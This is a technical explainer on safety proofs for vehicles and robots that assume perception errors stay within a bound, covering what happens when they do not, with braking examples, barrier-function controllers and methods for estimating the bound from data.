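# Safety guarantees that assume bounded errors, and what happens when the errors are larger

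## What a bounded-error safety guarantee promises

A bounded-error safety guarantee is a mathematical proof that a system stays safe as long as some error stays below a stated size. The system may be a car, an aircraft, a robot or a program that classifies images. The error may lie in a sensor reading, a model's estimate or data that an attacker has altered. Engineers usually write the stated size as ε (epsilon) and call it the error bound. A certificate is the full proved statement that the system has a certain safety property whenever certain assumptions hold, including the assumption that the error stays below its bound.

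Error bounds have become harder to justify as vehicles and robots have come to rely on learned perception, in which a trained model estimates the state of the world from images, lidar or other sensor data. In the science magazine Nautilus, Luca Carlone of MIT says that the part of an autonomous vehicle that steers and brakes uses well-established technology, but acts on perception results that nobody has guaranteed. Sayan Mitra's group at the University of Illinois writes a "perception contract", which sets a range the perception error has to stay within, and then proves the vehicle safe for every error in that range. In the magazine's analogy, a driver whose speedometer is never wrong by more than 5 mph can avoid speeding by keeping the needle 5 mph under the limit.

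### A car that brakes for an obstacle

The same reasoning works for distances. A car drives at 15 m/s (54 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle and can brake at a steady 6 m/s². Its stopping distance is v²/(2a) = 15²/(2 × 6) = 18.75 m. The car has only an estimate of the distance to the obstacle, which comes from its perception module. Its designers assume that the estimate is never wrong by more than 1.5 m, so they have the car brake when the estimate falls to 18.75 + 1.5 = 20.25 m.

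If the reading is 20.25 m and the error is at most 1.5 m, the obstacle is at least 18.75 m away, so the car is guaranteed to stop in time.

If the estimate is instead 4 m too long, the obstacle is really 16.25 m away when the estimate reads 20.25 m. The car reaches it with v² = 15² − 2 × 6 × 16.25 = 30, a speed of about 5.5 m/s, or 20 km/h. A case in which the actual error is larger than ε is called an exceedance, and the excess (here 2.5 m) is the overshoot. The speed at impact is √(2 × 6 × overshoot), so even a 10 cm overshoot causes a collision at about 1.1 m/s.

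In the example, the brakes take effect the instant the estimate reaches 20.25 m, but every real car has some reaction delay. At 15 m/s, a delay of a tenth of a second uses up 1.5 m, the entire allowance for perception error.

### The "if" in the certificate

Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, write the general form as an implication:

(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (u ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G)

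The model that the engineers analysed is m, and x is the data and other material they used at design time. Ĝ is the guarantee they proved about these. The real system is w, its operating environment is e, and G is the corresponding claim about the real system in that environment. The assumption A is about m, x, w and e together, which are written as u. For the car, m is the stopping-distance equation and x might be the test recordings that the 1.5 m figure came from, while w is the actual car and e is today's road, traffic and light. The proof establishes Ĝ, but A must be true for the result to carry over to the road.

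When A is false, the implication is still true, but it no longer tells us whether the car will crash. An estimate that is 4 m too *short* also breaks the 1.5 m assumption, yet the car then brakes early and stops 5.5 m from the obstacle. An error larger than the bound removes the proved reason for expecting safety, though the car may still stop in time. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) calls the guarantees "void" in circumstances that do not match the assumptions.

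Published theorems have the same form as the braking proof but use more mathematics. In *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2020), Dean, Taylor and colleagues prove that a controller keeps a system inside its safe set if the error in the estimated state never exceeds ε(y), a bound that may vary with the sensor measurement y. (A control barrier function is non-negative where the system is safe, and restricts the controller to actions that keep the function non-negative.) The main theorem of *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) keeps a system within a safe region if the perception function conforms to its contract. Neither theorem covers larger errors.

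The condition is often hard to find in the literature. Li and colleagues reviewed 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 on the control, verification and runtime assurance of computer-controlled physical systems, and extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees. When they sorted the assumptions by subject, 53.8% of the labels they assigned concerned modelling and only 8.5% concerned sensing, perception and estimation. They conclude that many analyses assume accurate sensing without stating it. The 8.5% figure may be too low, since they concede that their broad "abstraction" label may have included assumptions that belonged under perception. Still, safety was the most common kind of guarantee in the sample, and it seems unlikely that so many safety proofs could hold without accurate sensing.

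### Inputs, estimates and motion

An error bound can apply to changes in a system's input, errors in its estimate of the state, or disturbances of its motion. These are measured in different units, and a bound on one gives no protection against the others.

A bound on input changes limits how much the raw data can differ from what the sensor should have delivered, such as how much an attacker can alter each pixel of a camera image. It does not directly limit the resulting error in metres, because a neural network may turn a tiny change in pixels into a large change in its output. *GUARDIAN* (2026), which describes a safety filter for systems whose perception is under attack, therefore has to assume that both the attack strength ε and the error in the estimated state are small enough. Perturbations affect the system in such complicated ways that this assumption has to be checked while the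 system runs.

The braking example bounds the error in the estimated state, allowing at most 1.5 m of range error from any source. Dean and colleagues use the same kind of bound.

Disturbances, such as wind, slope and loss of grip, act on the vehicle itself. Suppose the road is damp and the car can brake at only 5 m/s² instead of 6. Its stopping distance grows to 22.5 m. Even with a perfect range estimate, it still starts braking 20.25 m from the obstacle and hits it at about 4.7 m/s. The range error stayed within the 1.5 m bound, but the certificate failed because its assumption about the brakes didn't hold.

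### Worst-case and probabilistic guarantees

All the guarantees described so far are worst-case. They hold for every error up to ε, including the most damaging one, and proving them doesn't require knowing how likely any error is. This is a strength when an adversary chooses the error. But the certificate contains no probability, so a reader cannot tell from "1.5 m" whether larger errors occur once a minute or once a century. Li and colleagues criticize fixed bounds in general for leaving the degree of assurance unclear.

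A probabilistic guarantee has the likelihood written in. The form that Li and colleagues recommend has two layers:

Pr over data [ Pr over runs [guarantee holds] ≥ 1 − α ] ≥ 1 − δ

The inner probability is over what happens on the road, and the outer one is over which data happen to be collected. With α = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, if engineers repeated the whole data collection many times, at least 95% of the repetitions would produce a car that is safe on at least 99.9% of its runs.

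A probabilistic guarantee can still depend on errors staying within bounds. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) studies a "shield", a program that blocks an agent's action when the action might be unsafe. Scarbro and Mangal use labelled data to compute an interval for each rate at which the perception module reports one thing when another is true. All the true rates lie inside their intervals with a confidence the user chooses. If they do, every action the shield allows meets a stated minimum probability of safety. The confidence level applies to the conditions under which the data were collected. If the error rates change after deployment, they may fall outside the intervals, and Scarbro and Mangal aim to guard against such a change only as far as is feasible.

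Some probabilistic guarantees concern an average over time. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) repeatedly adjusts a bound based on past errors, and proves that the bound holds for a proportion 1 − α of time steps in the long run. With α = 0.05 and ten steps a second, the bound may fail once every two seconds on average, and the failures could cluster while the car is braking. The paper accepts that individual steps can go wrong and argues that the system can often recover from them. That is plausible for a robot with room to manoeuvre, but less so for a car 16 m from an obstacle.

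### From a proof to a probability of harm

A worst-case certificate contains no probability of harm, but it does yield a limit on one. Let A be the event that all the assumptions hold and H the event that the system causes the harm which the certificate rules out. Then

P(H) = P(H | A) × P(A) + P(H | not A) × P(not A)

If the proof is correct, harm cannot occur while the assumptions hold, so P(H | A) = 0 and the first term vanishes. Nothing is known about P(H | not A) except that it is at most 1. Therefore

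P(harm) ≤ P(an assumption fails) = 1 − P(A)

When a guarantee depends on several assumptions, the probability that at least one fails is no larger than the sum of their separate failure probabilities, whether or not the failures are independent. If the car's range error, braking force and reaction time each go outside their limits in at most one braking out of 10,000, a collision happens in at most three out of 10,000. That limit applies to each braking. Over a thousand brakings, the same sum only guarantees that the probability of a collision is at most 0.3.

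Dependability engineers, who study how computer systems fail, have a name for P(A). They call it assumption coverage: the probability that the assumptions behind a certificate hold in actual use. It is broader than the coverage of an error bound, which is the probability that one particular error stays within ε under a stated way of sampling cases. David Powell of the French laboratory LAAS-CNRS set out the idea in a 1992 paper on failure mode assumptions. Powell (2004), in *Matching Distributed System Models to Reality*, restates it as

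Pr(property) = Pr(property | X) × Pr(X) + r

where X stands for the assumptions and r for the chance that the property holds although X does not. (Powell writes this remainder as ε, but it has nothing to do with an error bound.) A correct proof makes Pr(property | X) equal to 1, so the probability of safety is at least Pr(X). This is the inequality above, seen from the safe side.

Powell nevertheless describes assumption coverage as an *upper* bound on dependability, which seems to contradict the lower bound. The two agree only if r is negligible, meaning that the system almost always fails when its assumptions do. This is false for the car, because every estimate that is far too short adds to r. Ruchkin and colleagues use the probability that the assumptions hold as an indirect estimate of the chance of safety, and they state explicitly that this requires safe behaviour outside the assumptions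 to be rare. Without that condition, assumption coverage is only a lower bound on the probability of safety.

One way to raise the floor is to assume less. If assumption X implies assumption Y, then Y has at least the coverage of X. For example, a bound of 4 m holds in every case where a bound of 1.5 m holds, and in some others, but with the 4 m bound the car has to start braking at 22.75 m.

In Powell's field, assuming worse failures can make a system less reliable, because tolerating them takes more computers. If the computers in a network fail only by stopping dead, two are enough to tolerate one failure. If a failed computer may do anything, including sending contradictory messages, it takes four. In Powell's example, each computer fails once in five years on average and a mission lasts ten hours. The four-computer design then fails in about 3 out of 10 million missions. The two-computer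 design fails in about 1 out of 10 million if 99.99% of failures are clean stops, but in nearly 50 out of 10 million if only 99% are. The more cautious assumption is better only when clean stops make up less than about 99.94% of failures. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, the field's standard taxonomy, by Avizienis et al., also warns that conservative assumptions require more redundancy and more complicated mechanisms, which can make the whole system less dependable.

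*Quantifying the reliability of proven SPIDER group membership service guarantees* (Latronico, Miner and Koopman, 2004) shows how much assumption coverage can vary under a single proof. SPIDER is a fault-tolerant design for aerospace electronics, and its group membership service lets components agree on which of them are still working. The proofs assume a maximum number of faults. Across 12,600 modelled configurations, the probability that this assumption fails during a one-hour mission ranged from below 10⁻¹¹ to above 10⁻³, although the proofs were equally sound throughout. These figures come from models of hardware failure, for which engineers have fault arrival rates. Even so, Avizienis et al. judge that checking assumptions precisely against reality "exceeds by far what is generally achievable". Engineers have no such rates for learned perception.

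### Heavy tails

For the car, the coverage of the 1.5 m bound depends on how often large range errors occur, and the speed of a collision depends on how large they are. Both are questions about the tail of the error distribution, the part that describes rare, extreme values. A distribution has a heavy tail if its large values become rare more slowly than exponentially. In symbols, for an error E,

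e^(tx) × P(E > x) → ∞ as x → ∞, for every t > 0

The factor e^(tx) grows exponentially while P(E > x) shrinks. In a heavy tail, their product eventually grows without bound, however small t is. A Gaussian (the bell curve) is not heavy-tailed, because its tail shrinks roughly like e^(−x²/2σ²), where σ is the standard deviation, and the product goes to zero for every t. A power law is heavy-tailed. If P(E > x) = (c/x)^k for all x above some c, then each doubling of x divides the probability by 2^k, whereas in a Gaussian tail each doubling divides it by a much larger factor than the one before. The log-normal distribution lies between the two and also counts as heavy-tailed.

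Strictly speaking, a sensor with a maximum range cannot have heavy-tailed errors, because its errors are bounded. For a real perception module, "heavy-tailed" means that the probability of an error falls slowly as its size increases toward that bound.

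## How a perception-error bound is built into a safe controller

The braking car allows for its perception error by starting to brake 1.5 m early. This margin is easy to work out because the error and the margin are both distances. For a machine that has to balance or steer, the margin needed for a given error is less obvious. The measurement-robust control barrier function of Dean and colleagues gives a general way to calculate it.

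### The barrier condition with perfect sensing

The method applies to systems that move according to

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u

Here x is the state (positions, speeds, angles) and u is the control input, such as a force or an acceleration. The function f describes how the system moves without control, and g describes what the control does to it. The designer picks a function h that is non-negative exactly where the system is safe. Its rate of change is

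ḣ = L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u

where L_f h(x) is the rate at which h would change with no control and L_g h(x) is the change that each unit of control adds. The ordinary barrier condition limits how fast h may fall:

L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u ≥ −α(h(x))

The function α is increasing, with α(0) = 0, and the simplest choice is α(h) = h. When h is large, the condition allows h to fall quickly. At the edge of the safe set, h is zero, so the condition does not allow h to decrease and the system cannot leave the set. Engineers put the condition into a safety filter, which takes the action proposed by another controller and replaces it with the nearest action that satisfies the condition.

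For the car, the state is the distance d and the speed v, and u is the acceleration. A suitable h is d − v²/12, the distance left after subtracting the stopping distance. At 15 m/s, with α(h) = h, the barrier condition is u ≤ −6 + 0.4h. The car therefore has to brake at 3 m/s² or more when h is 7.5 m, and at the full 6 m/s² when h is zero.

### Adding the error bound

A real controller does not have x. It has a measurement y = p(x), such as a camera image, and an estimate computed from it:

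x̂ = x + e(x)

The designer does not know the error e(x) but assumes that its size ‖e(x)‖ is at most ε(y) for every measurement y that a safe state can produce. Obtaining ε is a separate problem.

Ideally, the controller would choose an action that satisfies the barrier condition at every state compatible with the measurement. Dean and colleagues write down this requirement but do not use it, because it is difficult to verify and may be impossible to enforce in a fast optimization. They evaluate the condition only at the estimate and subtract a margin:

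L_f h(x̂) + L_g h(x̂)u − ε(y)(K_f + K_α + K_g‖u‖) ≥ −α(h(x̂))

The three K's are Lipschitz constants, which limit how steeply a function can change. When the state changes by one unit, L_f h changes by at most K_f, α(h) by at most K_α and L_g h by at most K_g. If the state estimate is wrong by ε, the calculated effect of the uncontrolled motion can therefore be off by up to εK_f, the permitted rate of fall by up to εK_α, and the effect of the control by up to εK_g‖u‖. This last error bound grows with the size of the control action, so more violent manoeuvres need more margin.

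Suppose the car's speed is known exactly and only the distance is uncertain. L_f h and L_g h depend on speed alone, so K_f and K_g drop out. K_α is 1, the margin is 1.5, and the condition becomes u ≤ −6 + 0.4(ĥ − 1.5), where ĥ is h computed from the estimated distance. The car has to brake fully by the time the estimated distance is 20.25 m, as before. If the speed were uncertain too, K_f and K_g would enter the condition, and the margin would depend on how hard the car brakes.

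### Why the proof works

Let c(x, u) = L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u + α(h(x)). The system is safe if c is non-negative at the true state, but the controller can compute c only at the estimate. The Lipschitz constants limit the difference between the two:

|c(x, u) − c(x̂, u)| ≤ (K_f + K_α + K_g‖u‖) × ‖x − x̂‖ ≤ (K_f + K_α + K_g‖u‖) × ε(y)

The tightened condition makes c(x̂, u) at least as large as the right-hand side, so c(x, u) ≥ 0. This means the ordinary barrier condition holds at the true state, and the ordinary safety theorem applies.

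By the same arithmetic, if the error exceeds ε, c(x, u) can fall below zero by up to (K_f + K_α + K_g‖u‖) times the excess. At the edge of the safe set, h may then decrease at up to that rate.

### What the theorem assumes

Besides the bound on e(x), the theorem has these conditions:

- The designer knows f and g exactly, and no wind or other disturbance acts on the system.
- The sensor is deterministic, so the same state always produces the same measurement. A camera meets this condition only if the light and the weather never change, or count as part of the state.
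- A single measurement is enough to recover the whole state. One photograph does not show speed, so a camera alone fails this test. Dean and colleagues leave estimators that combine measurements over time, such as Kalman filters, to future work.
- The estimator's output changes smoothly with its input (technically, it is locally Lipschitz).
- The designer knows K_f, K_α and K_g. The theorem states them for the safe set, but an estimate can lie just outside it, so they have to hold there as well.
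- For every measurement that a safe state can produce, some action satisfies the tightened condition. The theorem puts no limit on how large that action may be.
- The controller's output also varies smoothly, and the controller acts continuously instead of at intervals.
- The system starts inside the safe set.

### When no action satisfies the condition

Each unit of control effort can raise ḣ by at most ‖L_g h(x̂)‖, and it adds εK_g to the margin. If the gain exceeds the cost, a strong enough action will always satisfy the condition. Otherwise the best choice is to do nothing, and the system's natural motion has to satisfy the condition unaided. A suitable action therefore exists only if

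ε(y) < max{ ‖L_g h(x̂)‖ / K_g , (L_f h(x̂) + α(h(x̂))) / (K_f + K_α) }

for every estimate that can occur. Dean and colleagues also give a version that uses true states in place of estimates. It is sufficient but not necessary, and it halves both fractions. If ε is too large at even one point, the theorem no longer applies.

The error limit can be very low. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada, 2025) studies a one-dimensional system, ẋ = x(x − 1.05)(x + 1.05) + (1 − x²)u, whose state must stay between −1 and 1. The system satisfies the ordinary barrier condition with h = 1 − x², but the control has no effect at x = ±1, where only a weak natural drift pulls the state back inside. With α(h) = h, the Lipschitz constants on the safe set are K_f = 3.59, K_α = 2 and K_g = 4. At x = 1 the sufficient condition becomes ε < 0.205/(2 × 5.59), or about 0.018, which is less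 than 2% of the distance from the centre of the safe set to its edge.

Limits on the control make the problem worse, because the tightened condition can require more braking than the car is capable of, even when the car is safe. Suppose the obstacle is 19.5 m away and the estimate is 19 m, an error well inside the 1.5 m bound. The tightened condition then requires braking at 6.5 m/s², which the car cannot do, although full braking would stop it in 18.75 m, before it reached the obstacle.

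### What a slack variable gives up

A filter that finds no permissible action has no output, which is unacceptable in a moving vehicle. The usual remedy is to add a slack variable s ≥ 0 to the condition, which allows a shortfall at a price. The filter then minimizes

½‖u − u_desired‖² + p s²

where p is a large penalty, subject to the tightened condition with −α(h(x̂)) − s on the right-hand side. This problem always has a solution, but the solution may be unsafe. All that remains of the proof is c(x, u) ≥ −s, so at the edge of the safe set h may fall at a rate of up to s.

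The size of p affects how hard the filter brakes. In the example with the 19 m estimate, suppose the desired action is to keep a constant speed. The filter brakes at the full 6 m/s² with p = 1, but at only 3.6 m/s² with p = 0.1, although the barrier condition at the true distance requires 5.7 m/s².

If s never exceeds some maximum, the system may still stay inside a somewhat larger set. Dean and colleagues cite earlier work that makes this precise. But nobody knows that maximum in advance, so the designer cannot say how much larger the set is.

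The safety theorem also requires a controller whose output varies smoothly. Dean and colleagues prove this property for the version with slack but leave the question open for the version without it, so neither version has been shown to meet every condition of the theorem.

### The Segway tests

Dean and colleagues tested their filter on a simulated Segway, with a safe set that limits its pitch angle and pitch rate. In one test they subtracted a constant 0.2 from the true pitch angle and set ε to the same value. The Segway left the safe set with an ordinary barrier filter but stayed inside with the measurement-robust filter.

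In a more realistic test, a model trained on 800 labelled images estimated the Segway's position and pitch from a virtual camera running at 15 frames a second. The labels contained random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. With ε again at 0.2, the outcome was the same. The ordinary filter failed even though its largest estimation error, 0.183, was within the bound. The largest error in the robust run was 0.201, slightly above the bound, so the certificate did not strictly cover that demonstration.

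The Lipschitz constants were not certain either. Dean and colleagues estimated each one as the steepest slope between neighbouring grid points, which can underestimate but never overestimate the true constant. They also show only one trajectory per filter in each test. The simulation suggests that the margin helps, but it is weak evidence that the theorem's conditions hold.

*Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Cosner, Singletary and colleagues, 2021) applied the method to a real Segway with a stereo camera. The Segway was driven at 1 m/s towards a line 2 m from the origin, with ε set to 0.4 m. Without the margin, it crossed the line after 6.7 seconds; with the margin, it stayed behind it.

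Cosner and colleagues also accounted for the motors' limits. They restricted the Segway to states from which a simple backup controller can bring it to a stable upright position within one second without crossing the line. This ensures that a safe action always exists when sensing is perfect. When it is imperfect, their theorem still assumes that some action satisfies the tightened condition, a problem they leave for future work. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) addresses this gap. It defines a time-varying set of state estimates for which the true state is safe, and proves that at least one safe controller exists there.

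### Bounding the error by distance from the training data

The measurement-robust design takes the error bound ε as given. *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (Dean, Matni and colleagues, 2019) instead derives a bound on the error from the behaviour of the whole system. It covers linear systems with known dynamics, in which a trained model estimates part of the state from images.

A trained model is usually most accurate near its training data. Dean, Matni and colleagues assume that its error is at most R₀ on the training examples and grows by at most S per unit of distance from them, out to some radius r. This assumption creates a circular problem, because the error stays small only if the system stays near the training data, which in turn requires the error to be small.

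Let D₀ be how far the system would stray from the training data with perfect perception. Let G be the largest distance that each unit of perception error can add. Then

error ≤ R₀ + S × distance
distance ≤ D₀ + G × error

If S × G is less than 1, the two inequalities combine into

error ≤ (R₀ + S D₀) / (1 − S G)

(The paper prints D₀ without the factor S, but its derivation gives the formula above.) The resulting distance must also stay within r, because the assumption about S holds only there.

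For example, take R₀ = 0.1, D₀ = 0.2 and S = 0.5. If G = 1, the error is at most 0.4. If the controller reacts more strongly to its measurements and G rises to 1.8, the bound rises to 2.0. At G = 2 there is no bound. The designer therefore looks for a controller with a small G, even though the system then follows its intended path somewhat less closely.

For one class of linear systems, Dean, Matni and colleagues construct an error function with slope S that makes the system unstable unless G is below 1/S. No proof that uses only S could therefore relax this worst-case condition for those systems.

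In tests on synthetic images and in the driving simulator CARLA, standard controllers drove the vehicle away from the training data until perception failed, while the robust controllers kept it close to that data. The guarantee still depends on S, which is estimated from samples. It also assumes that images depend only on the vehicle's state, so a bound on S does not limit the perception error when a pedestrian appears who was absent from the training images.

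### A margin that does not use the size of the error

The robust control barrier function of Nanayakkara and colleagues has no ε in its condition:

L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u + α(h(x)) ≥ γ₁‖L_g h(x)‖ + γ₂‖L_g h(x)‖²

The designer chooses the positive numbers γ₁ and γ₂, and the controller uses the estimate in place of x. If the control input is unlimited, an action that satisfies this condition exists wherever one satisfies the ordinary condition, because the margin disappears where the control has no effect. With limited inputs, such an action may not exist, as with the measurement-robust condition.

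The proof treats an estimation error as an error in the control. The controller applies the action that suits x̂ instead of the one that suits x. Suppose its output changes by at most K_u for each unit of change in the estimate. If the estimation error is at most ε, the action is wrong by at most K_u ε. Writing z for ‖L_g h(x)‖, this gives

ḣ + α(h) ≥ γ₁z + γ₂z² − K_u ε z

If K_u ε is no larger than γ₁, the right-hand side is never negative and the original safe set is protected. If K_u ε is larger, the right-hand side can fall to −(K_u ε − γ₁)²/(4γ₂), but no lower. The system then stays in a larger set, and if it starts outside that set, it converges towards it. With α(h) = h, γ₁ = γ₂ = 1 and K_u = 5, the guarantee weakens as follows:

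| Largest error ε | What the proof guarantees |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | h ≥ 0 |
| 0.2 | h ≥ 0 |
| 0.4 | h ≥ −0.25 |
| 0.6 | h ≥ −1 |
| 1.0 | h ≥ −4 |

This gradual weakening is an advantage over the measurement-robust theorem, which guarantees nothing once its bound fails. But a negative h is unsafe by definition. If h is the distance to a wall in metres, h ≥ −0.25 allows the vehicle to end up 25 cm inside the wall. The designer could prevent this by starting the original safe set 25 cm further from the wall. The controller can be built without knowing ε, but the designer needs ε to choose that buffer and to know what the controller guarantees.

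The table also assumes that a single K_u holds over the whole state space. For a controller that is merely continuous, Nanayakkara and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee. The designer fixes a bounded region around the safe set, and the guarantee depends on two thresholds for the error bound. Up to the lower threshold, the original set is safe. Between the two, the system stays in an enlarged set within the region. Above the upper one, the theorem does not guarantee that the system stays in the region. Nanayakkara and colleagues write in their introduction that motion stays bounded whatever the uncertainty, but their theorems support this only when a single K_u exists, and they concede that one may not. Both guarantees also require the error to stay below some finite ε at all times, so neither covers unbounded noise.

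Large values of γ₁ and γ₂ make the controller react more sharply to small changes in the estimate, which raises K_u and can lower the error at which the original set is no longer protected. They also make the controller too cautious. In a simulated corridor, with γ₁ = γ₂ = 2 and a small error of 0.1, the robot stayed in the middle instead of following its intended path. *Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty* (Daş, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the two numbers during operation to reduce this caution, but its method needs a bound on the error.

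### How the designs compare in trials

In *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error*, Rober, Jia and How (2026) flew a simulated quadrotor past an obstacle 1,000 times with each of several filters. Each flight had a constant estimation error, drawn at random from within the bound. They did not test the measurement-robust function of 2020, and they note that such a function may be difficult or impossible to find, especially when errors are large.

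| Filter | Unsafe flights, ε = 0.1 | Unsafe flights, ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary barrier function | 0.1% | 17.7% |
| Robust barrier function, γ₁ = γ₂ = 0.2 | 0% | 15.5% |
| Robust barrier function, γ₁ = γ₂ = 1 | 0% | 3.8% |
| Robust barrier function, tuned during flight | 0% | 15.7% |
| Safe for every possible state ("Duality") | 0% | 0% |
| Rober and colleagues' two designs | 0% | 0% |

The error stayed within its bound in every trial, including those that failed. The robust barrier function's failures do not contradict its theory, which at larger errors guarantees only that the system stays in the enlarged set. The quadrotor's inputs were also limited, so there may not always have been an action that satisfied the condition.

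The Duality filter allows only actions that are safe at every state compatible with the estimate, a strict requirement that Dean and colleagues avoided. It prevented all collisions, but took 45 milliseconds per step, compared with about half a millisecond for the ordinary filter. It was also slow to get around the obstacle in a simpler two-dimensional test. It is hard to find an action that suits all the possible states when some call for passing on the left and others on the right.

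Rober and colleagues propose two designs. The first takes the worst case only for the part of the condition that does not depend on the control. After choosing an action, it can check whether that action is provably safe for the assumed error bound. The second replaces the worst-case calculation with a trained neural network. On a four-legged robot with a deliberate 15 cm position error and natural drift, the network version avoided both obstacles in all ten trials, while an ordinary filter avoided both in seven. The network version was also faster than the first design, but it has no safety proof.

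## Where the numbers for the bound come from

The controllers in the previous section all need an error bound ε as an input. Engineers mainly obtain this bound by arguing that the error changes smoothly between densely spaced test points, taking the largest error seen in testing, fitting a perception contract to data, or using conformal prediction. All four methods need examples with a known true state, such as images labelled with the true distance to the obstacle.

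A feedback loop needs an error bound that holds at every state it may visit, and a low average error does not provide one. *Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control* (Dean and Recht, 2020) gives an example with a system that is unstable without control. Its perception is perfect everywhere in an interval except at one position, where the output is zero, so the average error over the interval is zero. Outside the interval, the output is always zero. A sequence of targets within the interval can still steer the system through the one bad position and out of the interval, after which it diverges.

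### Smoothness and dense sampling

Suppose engineers know the error at a set of tested states, and know that it changes by at most L for each unit of distance between states. If no state in the region is further than R from a tested one, then

ε = (largest error at the tested states) + L × R

*Safe Output Feedback Motion Planning from Images via Learned Perception Modules* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2022) proves a bound of this kind. If the braking car is tested every 2 m along the approach, every position is within 1 m of a tested one. If the largest error in the tests is 1.2 m and the error changes by at most 0.3 m per metre along the approach, ε is 1.2 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.5 m.

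This bound is a worst-case bound, not a probabilistic one, but the number of tests grows quickly as more conditions vary. Covering 50 m of approach at 2 m spacing takes 25 tests. If the car's lateral position, its heading, the sun's height, the sun's direction and the amount of rain also matter, and each needs 25 values, covering every combination takes 25⁶ tests, or about 244 million. Dean and Recht find similar growth for a method that learns perception from samples. With p measured quantities, halving their bound on lost performance takes 2^(p+4) times as much data, which is 64 times for two quantities and 1,024 times for six. They point out that many robotics problems have few dimensions.

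The other difficulty is that nobody can observe L directly. Dean, Matni and colleagues estimate S, their limit on how fast the error grows away from the training data, from a fine grid of measurements around each training point. The steepest slope found there, Ŝ, may be too low, so they add a margin:

S ≤ Ŝ(1 + η/τ) + Lη/τ

Here η is the largest distance from any state to the nearest grid point, and τ is a distance from the training point beyond which the steepest slope is assumed to occur. With Ŝ = 0.25, η = 0.1 m, τ = 1 m and L = 0.5, S is at most 0.325. But the formula depends on L, which is hard to know. A finer grid reduces the effect of a mistake in L but requires more samples. If a small movement makes the perception module lock on to a different object, the error jumps and no useful L exists.

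Dean, Taylor and colleagues use a similar argument to decide where to collect training data. They model the error at a state as at most Lγ + σ/√n, where n is the number of training examples within a distance γ and σ reflects the noise in their labels. With Lγ = 0.5 m and σ = 1 m, five nearby examples bring the bound below 1 m, more than 100 are needed to bring it below 0.6 m, and no number of examples can bring it below 0.5 m. States where the controller can tolerate little error therefore need much denser data. However, they based the value ε = 0.2 in their Segway simulation on the errors they had observed.

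### The largest error seen in testing

This is the easiest method. Engineers run n tests and set ε to the largest error, perhaps with something added for safety.

If the next case is exchangeable with the n test cases, meaning that every ordering of the n + 1 cases is equally likely, the chance that it has the largest error is 1/(n + 1), or about 1 in 1,001 after 1,000 tests. If the same chance applied to each frame, a car that processes ten frames a second would exceed the bound about once every 100 seconds. The safety theorem assumes that errors never exceed ε, but the tests support only the claim that they seldom do. The tests also give no information about how far errors exceed ε when they do.

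The calculation assumes that the 1,000 tests are independent and resemble actual use. Consecutive frames from one drive share the same weather and road, so 1,000 of them provide much less evidence than 1,000 independent tests.

### Perception contracts

A perception contract lets the bound vary with the state. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, define it as a function M that assigns to each true state x a set M(x) of permitted perception outputs. It has to satisfy two conditions:

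- **Conformance:** for every state in a chosen region, and every environment in a chosen range of lighting and weather, the actual output lies in M(x).
- **Correctness:** the system meets its safety requirement even if the output at each state can be anything in M(x).

If correctness and conformance both hold, and the region contains every state the system can reach, the real system is safe. For the braking car at a true distance d, M(x) is the interval from d − 1.5 m to d + 1.5 m. The stopping-distance calculation proves correctness, and conformance is the claim that the error never exceeds 1.5 m. Making the sets M(x) larger makes conformance easier to achieve but correctness harder to prove.

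Building the contract seems circular, since engineers must first know the reachable states that the contract is meant to limit. Li, Yang and colleagues start from a crude overestimate of the reachable region, and can then use the finished contract to prove a much stronger requirement.

An earlier version of the method derives the error bound from the controller's requirement. In *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2022) divide the states of a lane-keeping car into cells. In each cell they fit the typical perception output by regression, then calculate the largest radius around it that still lets the controller meet its requirement, which is that the tracking error must never grow. The data only show how often the perception output stays within that radius. Near the centre of the lane, the requirement shrinks the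 radius almost to zero, so the output nearly always falls outside it, even though the car is in no danger.

Li, Yang and colleagues start from conformance. They sample n combinations of state and environment, run the perception module on each, and fit the centre of M(x) by ordinary regression. They then fit its radius by quantile regression, which finds a curve that a chosen fraction of the errors lie below. For a fraction of 95%, each metre an error lies above the curve adds 0.95 to the loss and each metre below adds 0.05, so the curve with the smallest total loss leaves about one error in twenty above it. The resulting radius is small where perception is accurate and large where it is poor. If the safety proof fails with this contract, their algorithm narrows the range of states and environments and tries again. They applied it to aircraft landing and drone racing.

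#### How many samples a contract needs

Let p̂ be the fraction of the n samples that satisfy the contract, and p the probability that a new sample does. Hoeffding's inequality states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

p ≥ p̂ − √(−ln δ / 2n)

For a gap of 1 percentage point between p̂ and the guaranteed value, with δ = 0.1%, n has to be 6.908 / (2 × 0.01²), or about 34,500. A gap of 0.1 percentage points takes 100 times as many samples. Hsieh and colleagues collected at least 300 images per cell and set δ to 10%, which gives a gap of 6.2 percentage points.

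Hoeffding's inequality requires far more samples than necessary when p is close to 1. If p were below 99%, the chance that 688 independent samples would all satisfy the contract would be less than 0.99⁶⁸⁸, or about 0.1%. Observing no violations in 688 samples therefore supports the same claim as observing none in 34,500 samples under Hoeffding.

Both calculations require the contract to be fixed before the test samples are drawn. Li, Yang and colleagues fit the contract and calculate its conformance on the same samples, so the inequality does not strictly apply. Quantile regression fits the curve so that p̂ reaches its target on those samples, and a flexible enough curve can do this while fitting new cases badly. The simple remedy is a separate test set, which Hsieh and colleagues used.

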